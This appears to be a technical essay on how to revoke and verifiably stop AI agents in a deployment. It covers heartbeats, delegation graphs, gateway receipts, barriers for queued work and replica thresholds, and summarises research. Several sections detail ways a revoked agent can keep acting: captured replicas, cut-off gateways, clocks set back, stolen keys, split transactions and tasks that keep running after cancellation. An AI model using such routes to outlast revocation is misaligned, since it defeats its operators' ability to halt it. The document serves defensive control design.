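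The owner doesn't have the full 13 minutes to react, though. The proof by Ramil and colleagues treats any revocation during the wait as early enough, but one submitted at block 50 would become final only at about block 70, and they acknowledge in their example that such a late revocation could come too late. The owner has to notice the problem and submit the revocation before about block 44, which is just under nine minutes into the wait. The example is a calculation, not an experiment. An attacker who can delay the revocation's entry into the blockchain would leave the owner even less time.

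If a gateway holds large payments for ten minutes and requires a fresh heartbeat before releasing them, any revocation that takes effect more than 41 seconds before the release stops the payment. This works even if an attacker has cut the gateway off, provided its clock is sound. The delay gives the operator more than nine minutes to detect the misbehaviour. Faster revocation alone could not reverse a payment that had already gone out.

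An agent can avoid the wait by splitting its transactions. In the example by Ramil and colleagues, five trades of $10,000 would move the same $50,000 without delay, because only trades above $10,000 have to wait. The company would need to limit the total that each agent can spend without waiting. If the agent can use several gateways, they have to share one running total, and an isolated gateway that can't update that total should hold every payment.

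## Proving that a revocation has taken effect

An operator can calculate from delivery deadlines and expiry times when agent 18 should have lost its access. During an incident the operator also needs evidence that it has, and a confirmation on a screen is poor evidence. When a user deletes a Google API key (a code that programs use to identify themselves), Google's console displays the message "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests." In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon deleted ten keys and kept sending three to five requests a second with each. The last successful request came between 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16 minutes. One minute after deletion, one key still worked for 79% of requests and another for 5%, because the deletion reaches Google's servers at different times. Google declined to fix this, although it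 revokes service account keys in about five seconds.

Before collecting any evidence, the operator has to work out which agents the revocation is supposed to stop.

### Which agents should stop

Suppose the authority lets agents 17 and 42 write to a repository. Each of them delegates this permission to agent 18, which delegates it to agent 19. The operator then decides that agent 17 should never have involved agent 18, and withdraws only that delegation. A system that also revokes every delegation that follows from it would stop agents 18 and 19, even though agent 42's delegation still authorizes their work.

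*VERA* defines the correct result as a calculation on the delegation graph G, in which agents are points and delegations are links. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that at least one chain of valid links connects to the authority. Withdrawing link e should stop the agents in

reach(G) − reach(G without e),

which are those that had a chain before and have none afterwards. An agent belongs to this set exactly when every chain leading to it used e.

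| Links withdrawn | Agents that should stop | Agents that stop if the system removes the branch |
|---|---|---|
| 17 → 18 | None | 18 and 19 |
| 42 → 18 | None | 18 and 19 |
| Both of these | 18 and 19 | 18 and 19 |
| 18 → 19 | 19 | 19 |

Withdrawing two links together can stop agents that neither withdrawal would stop alone. Software that takes the shortcut of calculating each withdrawal separately on the original graph, then combining the results, would list no agents to stop here, although agents 18 and 19 no longer have any chain. *VERA* tested this shortcut on nearly 40,000 sets of two to four links leading into shared agents, sampled from random graphs of 80 agents. The shortcut missed at least one agent in an average of 21.25% of cases. The failure rate in practice can't be inferred from this figure, because the sampling concentrated on shared agents. But operators are likely to withdraw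 several links at once when mistakes are serious, such as after a thief has copied a parent's key.

The replicas in the example deployment have to do this calculation, since they decide which agents still get heartbeats. They should remove all withdrawn links from the graph and then look for remaining chains. If only the link from agent 17 is withdrawn, agent 18 still qualifies for heartbeats through agent 42. Agent 18 could then present those heartbeats with its old chain through agent 17 to a gateway that has not received the order, and keep any extra permissions agent 17 had given it. To prevent this, the design should change so that each heartbeat lists the links that are still valid as well as the agent's name.

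An operator who distrusts agent 18 itself has to withdraw every link into it and block new ones. Otherwise agent 42, or any other agent with the right permission, can put it back into use.

Systems that search only one organisation's records make the opposite mistake and stop too few agents. If agent 19 belongs to a partner company, a search of the operator's own register finds agent 18 but misses agent 19. *VERA*'s main test used 25 cases built with LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, and ran each 20 times. Across 1,960 simulated withdrawals, removing the branch gave the right answer in 35.7%, and searching a single organisation's records did so in 49.0%. The single-organisation search missed at least one agent in all 880 withdrawals whose effects crossed into another organisation. Real workflows may contain fewer shared agents than these 25 cases, but both mistakes result from the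 shape of the graph and will recur in any workflow with the same shape.

A partner company may not have the whole graph. *VERA* therefore sends the company the list of agents to stop and one intact chain for each agent that keeps its authority. For each agent to stop, it also sends a signed list of every delegation that agent has accepted. Without these signed lists, a dishonest issuer could hide the link from agent 42 and make agent 18 look cut off. The checking software rejected all 40 such attempts. Checking the evidence for a graph of 1,000 agents took about 0.23 seconds, and a gateway would run this check once per revocation, not at every action.

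This assumes that any one parent is enough to authorize an agent. If a company requires approval from two parents, losing either link should stop the agent, so the calculation has to change.

### Six stages from the order to the effect

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026), which shares two authors with *VERA*, divides a revocation into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened | In the example deployment |
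|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The replicas have signed and stored the order |
| C1 | The sender has put it in a lasting queue | The order is waiting to go out |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it | A machine that relays orders has answered "received" |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it | The relay has the order on its disk |
| C4 | Every gateway concerned has begun to refuse the agent and has issued a receipt | The operator holds 1,000 gateway receipts |
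| C5 | No action that the gateways should have blocked took effect in a stated period | The repository's own history contains no late write by agent 18 |

The revocation is complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. The stages in between help an engineer find where an order got stuck, but they don't prove that any agent has stopped.

The proof of this compares two histories, as in the argument about the cut-off gateway G. In both, the revocation reaches C3. In the first, the receiver passes it to all its gateways, and they refuse every call from the agent. In the second, the connection to one gateway fails, so that gateway keeps its old record and a call from the agent takes effect. A monitor with no evidence from after C3 cannot distinguish the two histories, so it must give the same answer in both. "Complete" would be wrong in the second, and any other answer would fail to certify the completed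 revocation in the first. The monitor therefore needs evidence from the gateways and the systems behind them, or an assumption that gateways will refuse the agent even if the revocation does not reach them, as they would with heartbeat expiry and sound clocks.

Receipts from the gateways are not enough either, because a captured or faulty gateway can issue one and still let the agent through. Liu and colleagues therefore take the evidence for C5 from the files and databases that an agent would have changed. This evidence covers only the listed gateways, the listed calls and a fixed period, so it cannot exclude actions at an unlisted gateway or after that period. If the agent never tried to act, finding no changes is also weak evidence that the revocation took effect.

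### Delivered, stored and ignored

Liu and colleagues tested whether an agent can still be active after delivery of its revocation has been confirmed. They rented 16 machines from Amazon, eight of which were gateways spread over three data-centre zones. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent each signed revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. They then made 225 calls with the revoked authority. Any call that got through wrote a file or a database row, and the researchers counted these directly instead of relying on the gateways' responses.

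They ran 30 blocks of tests, each with three phases:

- In normal operation, both receivers forwarded the revocation.
- In the fault phase, a firewall rule stopped receiver B from reaching its four gateways and left all other traffic alone.
- In the recovery phase, the researchers removed the rule and made the calls again.

The gateways refused every call in the normal and recovery phases. In every block, 112 of the 225 calls in the fault phase took effect, although receiver B had acknowledged the revocation and stored it on disk. The researchers then reran all 30 blocks on a new group of 16 machines and got identical results.

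The 112 calls are 49.78% of the total, but this figure is not an incident rate. The researchers had assigned those calls to receiver B's gateways before the test, so cutting off the gateways was bound to let them through. If receiver B had served two gateways instead of four, the share would have been about 25%. The 60 identical blocks also do not count as 60 independent observations. The experiment measures the damage once this particular connection has failed, not how often such connections fail.

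A second test replaced the fixed list of calls with a live agent, which chose each step after seeing the result of the last. The agent used the language model GPT-4.1 mini and worked on ten tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that work with files and databases. The researchers revoked the agent's authority after its first tool call and ran each task twice under each condition.

| | Revocation reached the gateways | Receiver stored it but did not pass it on |
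|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs in which the agent made further calls | 17 | 18 |
| Further calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Changes to files and databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent made 31 calls when the gateways refused it and 344 when they did not, probably because it soon gave up after being refused, so the drop in calls does not measure how much danger the revocation removed. The drop in changes, from 145 to none, is the useful comparison. Only 4 of the 60 runs in the whole test completed their task correctly, so the test measures whether revoked calls get through, not what competent agents would do. A stronger model would meet the same gateways with the same outdated records, and could do more with them.

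Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that collects the evidence from all six stages. It reports a violation if any revoked call succeeds, and a later receipt does not erase the violation. They compared it with simpler rules in eight prepared cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that treats C3 as completion wrongly passed all seven incomplete ones, and a rule that treats C4 as completion wrongly passed five. The monitor passed none of the seven, as expected, because the researchers wrote the cases to test it. On one machine, it took 3.8 seconds to store receipts from 1,024 gateways, so it would be practical for the example company to collect one from each of its 1,000 gateways.

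### What repair costs

Once the operator knows which gateways' receipts are missing, the system has to get the order to those gateways some other way. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways under ten simplified delivery methods. They expected the best results from a method they call repair, in which the authority sends the order directly and gateways that miss it can recover it from other gateways or a public log. In another method, log polling, each gateway reads a signed log every ten seconds.

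| Gateways that direct delivery fails to reach | Method | Revoked calls accepted per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Repair | 0.877 | 8.001 |
| 20% | Log polling | 50.549 | 6.001 |
| 50% | Repair | 1.663 | 9.501 |
| 50% | Log polling | 50.549 | 6.001 |

When 20% of the gateways missed the direct message, gateways using repair accepted about 98% fewer revoked calls than those using log polling. However, when 50% missed the message, repair exceeded the researchers' preset limit of 8.1 messages per gateway. By the researchers' rules, log polling passed at both levels, while repair passed only at 20%.

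That limit was a choice, and it seems a poor reason to prefer polling for stopping agents. In the worse case, repair adds about 3,500 short messages per order for the example company and prevents nearly 49,000 revoked calls. An operator with expensive connections might choose differently. These figures come from models of the methods, not tests of finished products, so the example company should measure both methods on its own network.

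Heartbeats received a failing grade in the same simulation, partly because expiry leaves no record that any particular gateway has refused the agent. An operator can rely on expiry to stop agent 18 but will have no evidence to show an auditor that a given gateway refused it.

Keycloak can push revocations to a receiver or let the receiver fetch them. Once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed revocation, Keycloak no longer lists it as waiting, so fetching cannot recover it if the receiver then fails to forward it. Repair therefore has to start when a gateway's receipt is missing rather than when a delivery fails, because delivery to the receiver can succeed without the revocation reaching the gateway.

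### Work that is already past the check

Even if all 1,000 gateways refuse agent 18, some of its work may have passed them earlier and not yet taken effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, produced this situation in several widely used systems, including Kafka, which stores streams of messages on servers called brokers. Santos-Grueiro paused a write request just after it passed the permission check, deleted the permission, waited until every broker had applied the deletion, and then released the request. Kafka stored the message in all ten trials.

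In 30 of 30 trials, Kubernetes, which manages programs on groups of machines, carried out requests after a revocation if they had passed the check before it. NATS, a messaging system, could report that no messages were left while a job it had already handed out went on to publish its result, which also happened in 30 of 30 trials. Santos-Grueiro paused the work at the worst possible moment, so these counts show that the gap exists but don't show how common it is.

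Kafka also exposed a mistake in Santos-Grueiro's own analysis. An early model treated the revocation as finished once all the brokers had applied it. The brokers had applied it, but the model ended before Kafka stores the message, which is the event that matters. The repaired version blocks new uses of the permission, then waits for earlier requests to finish before it reports success. With this change, none of the ten paused requests took effect after the report, and all ten legitimate requests in the test still completed.

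Besides waiting, a system can check the authority again at the last moment when the action can still be stopped. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), also by Santos-Grueiro, argues for this second check because a revocation may come after the agent last checked its own status, so even a compliant agent cannot be relied on to notice it. The service that carries out the action therefore has to make the check.

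Cancelling the task cannot replace either remedy. In tests of *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents' tasks across clouds and devices, every cancelled task ended up with the status "cancelled", even when its code never checked for a cancellation and went on to finish all twelve steps. *Airlock*'s comparison of stop controls notes that A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, guarantees only an attempt at cancellation.

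### A queued job that outlives three confirmations

Zhu and Wang build their protocol around the case of the queued message that outlasts a stopped agent. With times and a purchase added, it might run as follows. Agent 18 works under grant A. At 14:05 it reserves expensive computing time with an outside provider and puts a message in a queue, asking a remote worker to confirm the reservation. The operator notices a problem and acts:

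1. At 14:10:00 the operator cancels the task, and the task system acknowledges it.
2. At 14:10:05 the operator revokes agent 18's access token, and the issuer confirms.
3. At 14:10:10 agent 18's process exits.
4. At 14:15:00 the worker takes the message from the queue and confirms the reservation. The provider charges the company.

All three confirmations were true, but none covered the message or the reservation. The queue had accepted the message five minutes before the cancellation, and the reservation no longer depended on agent 18's token.

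Shutting down the worker would have prevented the purchase, but the worker also handles jobs under grant B, which is unrelated to agent 18. This is the two-parent problem again, now with work in progress. The operator needs to end everything that depends on grant A, wherever it has gone, and leave the rest running. Zhu and Wang call this state root-scoped quiescence. The root is the grant the authority came from, and quiescence means that nothing more can happen under that grant.

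### The cut, the barriers and the messages in transit

The protocol starts at 14:10:00 with a cut, a single durable step in which the service that records grants retires grant A. The same step fixes the list of places where work under the grant may be and the list of messages agents have sent under it that are still unaccounted for. After the cut, nobody can delegate or extend authority under grant A. Existing jobs can still act because the outside provider has not yet been notified of the cut.

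Each provider then installs a barrier at the point where it accepts actions. Suppose the computing provider does so at 14:10:04. When the worker tries to confirm the reservation at 14:15:00, the provider refuses the request because it depends on grant A and arrives after the barrier was installed.

If the worker had confirmed earlier, at 14:10:02, the request would have arrived after the cut but before the barrier, so the provider would have accepted it and the purchase would stand. The protocol allows this, but the provider must sign a receipt that identifies the purchase and its place before the barrier in the provider's own records. Each provider only has to order its own events, so the result does not depend on different companies' clocks agreeing.

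Messages in transit need separate treatment. Suppose the sender reports that it has finished its work and the worker reports that it has no jobs under grant A. Both can be right while a message travels between them, and a minute later the worker has a job. The protocol therefore gives every message a unique identifier, and requires exactly one recorded ending for each message on the list from the cut:

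- The recipient accepted it, and the resulting job is itself on record.
- A barrier rejected it.
- It expired under a deadline that the system enforces.

The check has to compare message identifiers, because the totals would still agree if one message were missing and another had been counted twice. The idea comes from older work on detecting when a distributed computation has finished, which also has to look for messages still in transit between idle machines. Here, however, the worker may stay busy under grant B, and an idle machine may still hold a timer or a reservation that can take effect later.

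A job may move from grant A to grant B if grant B is current and would have authorized the same operation by itself. The system must make the switch in a single step, leave the operation unchanged and issue a receipt. Relabelling the job is not enough, because an agent could then keep any job running by attaching it to a colleague's grant. If the job needed both grants from the start, losing grant A ends it.

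### Three verdicts

A verifier collects the signed reports from every place on the list and gives one of three verdicts.

The verdict "quiescent" means every barrier is in place, every message has a final outcome, and every remaining job has ended, can no longer act, or has moved to another grant. Every action that a provider accepted before its barrier must also have a receipt. Those actions may not have been reversed, and the worker may still be active.

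"Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something specific that is still open, such as an unfinished job under grant A or a message with no ending, so the operator knows what to pursue.

"Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. The computing provider may not have answered, or two of its reports may disagree. If the verifier has also found a job that is still open, it returns "not quiescent" instead, because gaps or conflicts in the other evidence don't change that finding.

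Waiting alone never changes either of the last two verdicts to the first. This is the most valuable rule in the protocol, because ordinary software often treats a timeout as if the work had ended. The rule also lets one uncooperative provider prevent a positive verdict forever. If a provider will neither list its pending work nor install a barrier, its answers look the same whether or not it still holds a job, and the operator has to contain the risk in another way, for example by blocking the company's payments to that provider. Zhu and Wang can promise an eventual certificate only if every provider eventually responds and every message is eventually resolved.

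### What 17 tests and 44 altered records can show

Zhu and Wang tested a small version of the protocol on cases like the queued job. In each of the central tests, a separate process had scheduled an action before the software intervened, and the process acknowledged the cancellation before trying to carry out the action.

| Intervention | Late action accepted | Late action refused |
|---|---|---|
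| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Cancellation and cut, no barrier | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Cancellation, cut and barrier | 0 | 2 of 2 |

The scheduled action was the same each time, so the comparison shows that the barrier stopped it. Other cases covered a restart, a process with outdated records, a missing barrier, a message in transit and a job moving to another grant. The results of all 17 cases matched what the researchers had specified beforehand.

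A second program checked the records of these runs without using the code that had produced them, and it confirmed all 17 results. The researchers also altered the records in 44 ways, for example by moving a message's send event to after the cut, and recalculated the checksums so that every altered record looked intact. The program rejected all 44, so it must have detected that the events themselves broke the rules.

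These tests are a good check of whether the software follows its specification. They can't be used to estimate how often the protocol would fail, because the researchers chose every case and alteration, and an alteration other than the 44 they tried might get through. The actions were harmless entries in a local file, and no real queue, bank or cloud provider took part. Zhu and Wang state that test labels named after services are not evidence about those services. Their claim about all possible runs depends on a mathematical proof, and the tests can't show that a particular provider meets the proof's premises.

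The most questionable premise is that the list is complete. If agent 18 has set a timer in an unlisted service, the verifier will not ask that service for a report and could miss the timer even when all the other evidence is in order.

### Evidence to demand

The evidence about agent 18 will not all arrive together. Replicas and gateways can answer within seconds, while an outside provider may need days. The operator should act on what is missing at each point and keep the status at "indeterminate" until the last item is in. For the example deployment, a complete file would contain the following:

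| Evidence to demand | What people may offer instead |
|---|---|
| A list of every agent that loses its authority, calculated with all the withdrawn links removed together | The branch below one agent, or separate results for each link |
| The list of gateways, services, queues and timers that the check covers, fixed at the moment of revocation | A statement that it covers "all systems" |
| Receipts from at least five replicas that they no longer sign heartbeats for these agents | Three signatures on the order |
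| A signed receipt from each gateway, naming the order and the time from which it refuses the agents | A "delivered" or "stored" status from a relay |
| For each honest gateway that cannot be reached, the time when the last heartbeat expires and the basis for trusting its clock | The fact that nobody has complained |
| Records from the repositories, databases and payment systems themselves, covering a stated period | The gateways' own logs, or the agent's word that it has stopped |
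| Confirmation of a barrier from every outside provider, with a receipt for each action it accepted earlier | An acknowledged cancellation, a revoked token or an ended process |
| One recorded ending for each message sent under the grant, matched by its identifier | Empty queues at both ends, or totals that agree |
| For each job that continues, a current grant that authorizes it independently | A new label on the old job |

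## Working through several attacks at once on one deployment

With receipts from the replicas and gateways that require fresh heartbeats, the company can make a definite promise about agent 18:

> This guarantee assumes that the attacker holds at most 2 of the 7 replicas and has copied no other replica's keys, and that the clocks of all honest replicas and gateways agree to within 1 second. Under these assumptions, every honest gateway refuses every action by agent 18 that requires a fresh heartbeat, starting 41 seconds after the operator receives the fifth receipt for the agent's revocation.

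The revocation has to withdraw every delegation to agent 18 and block new ones. A gateway counts as honest if it still makes its checks and holds the replicas' genuine public keys.

Once five replicas have sent receipts, at least three honest ones have stopped signing heartbeats for agent 18, and the other four replicas can't complete a heartbeat on their own. Any valid heartbeat therefore carries a signature that one of those three made before sending its receipt. Honest replicas sign only for the current interval, so agent 18's newest heartbeat dates from no later than the fifth receipt and expires within 41 seconds of that receipt.

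Once the fifth receipt has arrived, the promise holds even if the attacker cuts every cable. Before then, the attacker can delay the receipts, and the 41 seconds may not have started. Without an attack, the wait for receipts is negligible. If every message takes at most 0.1 seconds, the replicas receive the operator's request, exchange signatures and return their receipts within 0.3 seconds. *From Bracha to Coded MBRB* (Wang, Kullberg and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.07 to 0.18 seconds for complete broadcasts of one megabyte among 11 machines in Google's cloud, and a revocation order is about a thousand times smaller.

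Gossip adds a faster guarantee that depends on more conditions. If the honest gateways stay connected and at most 300 gateways are silent, all the honest ones refuse agent 18 within 13 seconds, with a failure probability below one in a million.

### Seven single attacks and five joint ones

In the table below, a cut-off gateway exchanges no messages with replicas or other gateways, but agent 18 can still reach it. The times exclude the fraction of a second that honest replicas normally need to learn of the order.

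| What the attacker does | Delivery stops agent 18 within | Expiry stops it within | Exposure window | Legitimate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captures 2 replicas | 13 s | 41 s | 13 s | Keep working if the other 5 replicas all sign |
| Captures 3 replicas | 13 s | 41 s | 13 s | Attacker can stop all 200 |
| Captures 5 replicas | No limit | No limit | No limit | Attacker can stop all 200 |
| Cuts off 100 gateways | No limit at those 100 | 41 s | 41 s | Stop if the cut also blocks their heartbeats |
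| Holds gateway clocks 30 s back | 13 s | 70 s | 13 s | May have trouble with new heartbeats |
| Captures 1 gateway | No limit there | No limit there | No limit there | Attacker can refuse them there |
| Steals 5 heartbeat keys | 13 s | No limit | 13 s | Keep working |
| Captures 2 replicas and cuts off 100 gateways | No limit at those 100 | 41 s | 41 s | Stop if the cut also blocks their heartbeats |
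| Does the same and hides the order from 3 honest replicas for T seconds | No limit at those 100 | T + 41 s | T + 41 s | Stop if the cut also blocks their heartbeats |
| Captures 2 replicas, cuts off 100 gateways and holds their clocks back without limit | No limit at those 100 | No limit at those 100 | No limit at those 100 | Attacker can stop them there |
| Captures 3 replicas and cuts all gossip | No limit | 41 s | 41 s | Attacker can stop all 200 |
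| Steals 5 heartbeat keys and cuts off 100 gateways | No limit at those 100 | No limit at those 100 | No limit at those 100 | Stop if the cut also blocks their heartbeats |

Two captured replicas do less harm than three, but if they refuse to sign, every heartbeat needs signatures from all five honest replicas. If one of those five then takes a minute to restart, all 200 agents stop.

With three captured replicas and no gossip, the attacker can stop every agent, but keeping agent 18 alive is harder. Once three of the four honest replicas have stopped signing for it, at most four replicas can still sign, one too few for a heartbeat. The operator can't rely on receipts to confirm this. Five receipts might come from the three captured replicas and only two honest ones, and the other two honest replicas could then complete a heartbeat with the captured three. Six receipts would be proof, but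 the captured replicas can withhold theirs. Three captures also exceed what the agreement protocol for grants tolerates. The written promise therefore covers at most two captures, even though expiry still works with four if every honest replica gets the order to stop signing.

Stealing five heartbeat keys is less damaging than capturing five replicas. The thief can produce heartbeats forever, but the company still controls the replicas and can use them to sign a revocation order, which gateways obey even when the heartbeat is fresh. This is true only if each replica uses separate keys for heartbeats, grants and orders. If each replica signs everything with one key, a thief with five of these keys can also issue agent 18 a new grant, and a thief with three can revoke any agent.

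The slow clocks can also make a gateway refuse honest agents. Deochake measured the 70 seconds with software that also rejects heartbeats dated in the future. If a gateway's clock is 30 seconds behind, every new heartbeat has a timestamp later than the gateway's current time. The gateway therefore refuses an honest agent that presents its newest heartbeat, but accepts a revoked agent that presents one saved from 30 seconds earlier. The gateway should treat the refusal as an alarm and move its clock forward to match the heartbeat.

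Neither delivery nor expiry helps at a captured gateway. The company can limit the damage by giving each gateway access only to the systems directly behind it. Where an outside provider carries out the action, the barrier that Zhu and Wang describe still works, because the provider makes its own check.

### What agent 18 needs in order to keep going

At an honest gateway, agent 18 can outlast the limits only if the revocation order has not arrived and the agent's heartbeat still looks fresh. To keep the order from arriving, the attacker has to cut the gateway off or prevent the replicas from signing an order. To keep the heartbeat looking fresh, the attacker has to set the clock back or obtain five signatures.

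Most attacks in the table can either block the order or prevent expiry, but not both. A cut cable blocks the order but does not stop a clock, and a stolen heartbeat key cannot stop an order from arriving. Delivery and expiry together therefore withstand more attacks than either could alone. However, both depend on the same replicas and gateways. Five captured replicas can block the order and sign the heartbeats, and a captured gateway ignores both the order and the expiry.

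They may share less obvious parts too. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of cutting off gateway G and an independent 1% chance of controlling its clock, so the chance of both is 0.01%. If G gets its time through the same router as its messages, an attacker who captures that router may be able to do both, which would bring the chance back to 1%. The time servers should therefore sign their replies, and G should discard late ones. The attacker can then block the time signal but not forge it, so the only remaining clock error is the slow drift of G's own clock.

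A limit on actions may be possible where a limit on time is not. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) estimates the damage from a compromised agent as its speed multiplied by the length of the window, and its design also limits the number of executions. At four calls a second, an agent can make 52 calls in 13 seconds, 164 in 41 seconds and 280 in 70 seconds. Suppose each gateway accepts at most 20 actions per heartbeat and keeps its own count. An agent that has saved an hour of heartbeats has 360 of them, so it gets at most 7,200 actions at that gateway. That is a lot, but the limit holds even if the attacker controls the clock, because the count doesn't depend on it. The limit doesn't help against stolen keys, because the thief can make more heartbeats.

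### Captured replicas and uninformed ones

The row with T seconds is the one a designer is most likely to forget. Until an honest replica learns of the revocation, it helps agent 18 as much as a captured one does. The agent survives at a cut-off gateway as long as

captured replicas + uninformed honest replicas ≥ 5.

An attacker who has captured two replicas has to hide the order from three honest ones, but capturing a third reduces that number to two. If the operator can only reach the last required replica by telephone, which takes five minutes, the exposure lasts five minutes and 41 seconds.

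Albouy, Frey and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast With a Message Adversary*, studied captures and lost messages together. In their model, the attacker controls up to t of n machines and can also suppress up to d copies of each message that an honest machine sends to everyone. They asked when reliable broadcast is possible, meaning that honest machines never accept conflicting messages from one sender, and that if one honest machine accepts a message, all but d of them do. On an asynchronous network, this requires

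n > 3t + 2d.

With seven replicas and two captures, d must be zero, so the deployment cannot tolerate any suppressed messages. With one capture, it can tolerate one suppressed copy.

Revocation orders are easier to spread because they never conflict, so the replicas don't have to agree on one. Suppose the operator sends an order with three valid signatures to all seven replicas, two of which are captured. If the attacker blocks the copies to two honest replicas, the other three honest replicas still stop signing, and agent 18 can get at most four signatures. Reliable broadcast under the same attack (t = 2, d = 2) would need 11 replicas.

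Grants have no such advantage. *XFT* (Liu, Viotti and colleagues, 2015) compares protocols by counting captured, crashed and cut-off replicas together. By that count, seven replicas running a Byzantine agreement protocol keep a consistent record even if two are captured and any number are cut off. However, they can approve new requests only while at most two replicas in total are captured, crashed or cut off.

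The design by Liu, Viotti and colleagues needs fewer resources than the Byzantine protocol, and with seven replicas it tolerates three captures if no others are down or cut off. One captured replica and three cut-off ones could make its records inconsistent. They call such a situation "anarchy" and recommend the design where an attacker cannot easily coordinate captures with network cuts. That is sensible for accidental faults, but a revocation authority exists partly to handle attackers who do coordinate them, so it should use the Byzantine protocol despite the extra resources.

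### Stopping too many agents or too few

The company can fail to stop a revoked agent, or it can stop legitimate ones by mistake. The thresholds determine how many replicas an attacker has to capture to cause each error.

Suppose a revocation order needs r signatures and a heartbeat needs h. The attacker can stop every agent by signing false orders, which takes r captures, or by withholding heartbeat signatures, which takes 8 − h. To keep a revoked agent alive at a cut-off gateway, the attacker can forge heartbeats with h captures or block the order with 8 − r, since honest replicas keep signing heartbeats if no order exists. An attacker will choose the cheaper way each time:

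captures needed to stop everyone = min(r, 8 − h)

captures needed to keep a revoked agent alive = min(h, 8 − r)

The first is at most r and the second at most 8 − r, so their sum is at most 8. The best choices set r + h = 8 and reach that total. Among those choices, if the company raises the number of captures needed to cause one error by one, the number needed to cause the other falls by one.

| Signatures on order / heartbeat | Captures needed to stop everyone | Captures needed to keep a revoked agent alive | Yearly standstill from ordinary outages |
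|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 7 | 1 | 7 | 25 days |
| 2 / 6 | 2 | 6 | 18 hours |
| 3 / 5 | 3 | 5 | 18 minutes |
| 4 / 4 | 4 | 4 | 11 seconds |
| 5 / 3 | 5 | 3 | Under a second |

The last column is calculated as if each replica were offline 1% of the time, independently of the others. It leaves out the half-minute for which old heartbeats still work. Shared causes of failure would make every figure worse, especially the small ones.

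The company's choice of 3 and 5 is as strict against rogue agents as it can be without letting two captured replicas force a shutdown. Moving to 4 and 4 would nearly eliminate accidental standstills and make sabotage harder, but an attacker with two captured replicas would then have to hide a revocation order from only two honest replicas instead of three. For agents that can delete data or move money, that added risk seems too great to accept just to avoid 18 minutes of standstill a year.

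The company can set different heartbeat thresholds for different actions. Gateways count the signatures themselves, so they could accept four for an internal search and require six for a large payment. If two replicas went offline, large payments would stop while ordinary work continued. Some attacks would still let a revoked agent search, but not make large payments.

Adding replicas raises the combined number of captures needed to cause the two errors. With 10 replicas the total is 11, so the company could require an attacker to capture four replicas to force a wrongful shutdown and seven to block a necessary one. This helps only if the added replicas do not fail for the same reasons as the existing ones.

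### Tests with several faults at once

Tests of agent controls mostly inject one kind of fault at a time. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), which presents a protocol for halting agents and keeping proof of the halt, tests clock drift, mismatched keys, simultaneous writes, altered logs and duplicate submissions in separate experiments. In its clock test, which tried 13 offsets, the software accepted evidence if the clocks differed by at most 300 seconds and rejected it otherwise. This confirms that the clock check works on its own, but doesn't show how it behaves when someone has also altered the log.

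Laws and Nita-Rotaru likewise tested their gossip-based agent system against crashing agents in one experiment and against an agent that returned irrelevant results in another. Deochake also ran separate tests for the cut connection, the slow clock and the stolen child key. The table rows that combine attacks on replicas, links and clocks are therefore derived, and I know of no published experiment that reproduces them.

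The closest published test comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran broadcast programs against silent machines and suppressed messages together. Two of the programs follow the rule n > 3t + 2d, where n is the number of machines, t is the number silenced, and d is the maximum number of copies of each broadcast that are suppressed. In a simulated network of 30 machines, the researchers silenced 5 machines and suppressed up to 7 copies of every broadcast, and 18 machines accepted the message, exactly the number the theory guarantees. When they silenced 7 and suppressed up to 5 copies, no machine accepted it. The two numbers add up to 12 in both tests, but the rule gives more weight to silenced machines, so the first test satisfies it (3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29) and the second does not (3 × 7 + 2 × 5 = 31).

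Wang and colleagues do not claim that delivery always collapses just past the limit. They also chose the suppressed copies at random, but an attacker would choose the most damaging ones.

Other tools can produce more devious combinations:

- *Twins* (2020) imitates a captured replica without any malicious code. It runs two unmodified copies of the replica with the same identity and keys, and the tester controls which machines each copy can reach. In the example deployment, one copy of replica 2 could receive the order and issue a receipt while the other kept signing heartbeats.
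- Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Predicting Distributed System Performance under Faults (Extended Version)*, inject faults into a mathematical model before anyone builds the system. Their library has seven kinds, including crashes, network partitions and contradictory messages, and can combine them. The tool estimates averages from many random runs. This suits the question of how long replicas usually take to learn of an order, but an attacker aims for the worst run.
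- Molly traces which messages a correct result depended on and builds combinations of faults that target them. *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with the more common practice of injecting partitions, delays and pauses largely ad hoc, but warns that systematic methods struggle as systems grow.

A short program can check every case in the logic behind the table. Each of the seven replicas is captured, informed or uninformed, the order has reached the gateway or not, and the clock is sound or not, which makes 3⁷ × 4 = 8,748 combinations. The program would check only the reasoning, not the software or its timing.

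To test the software, the company can run twin copies of replicas 1 and 2, cut off 100 gateways and hide the order from two honest replicas. Agent 18 should lose access at those gateways within 41 seconds after the third honest replica stops signing. In a second test, the company can hide the order from three honest replicas, and agent 18 should keep its access. If the agent loses access in this second test, the test is probably not injecting the intended faults. If the company repeats the first test with the gateways' clocks set back 30 seconds, agent 18 should take about 70 seconds to lose access.

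## What a revocation guarantee says about stopping an AI agent

The company can promise that every honest gateway refuses agent 18 within 41 seconds of the fifth receipt. A manager who asks whether agent 18 has stopped usually wants to know more than whether gateways refuse it. Its program may still be running, a copy may be running on someone else's computer, and the files it deleted this morning are still missing.

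### Five meanings of "stopped"

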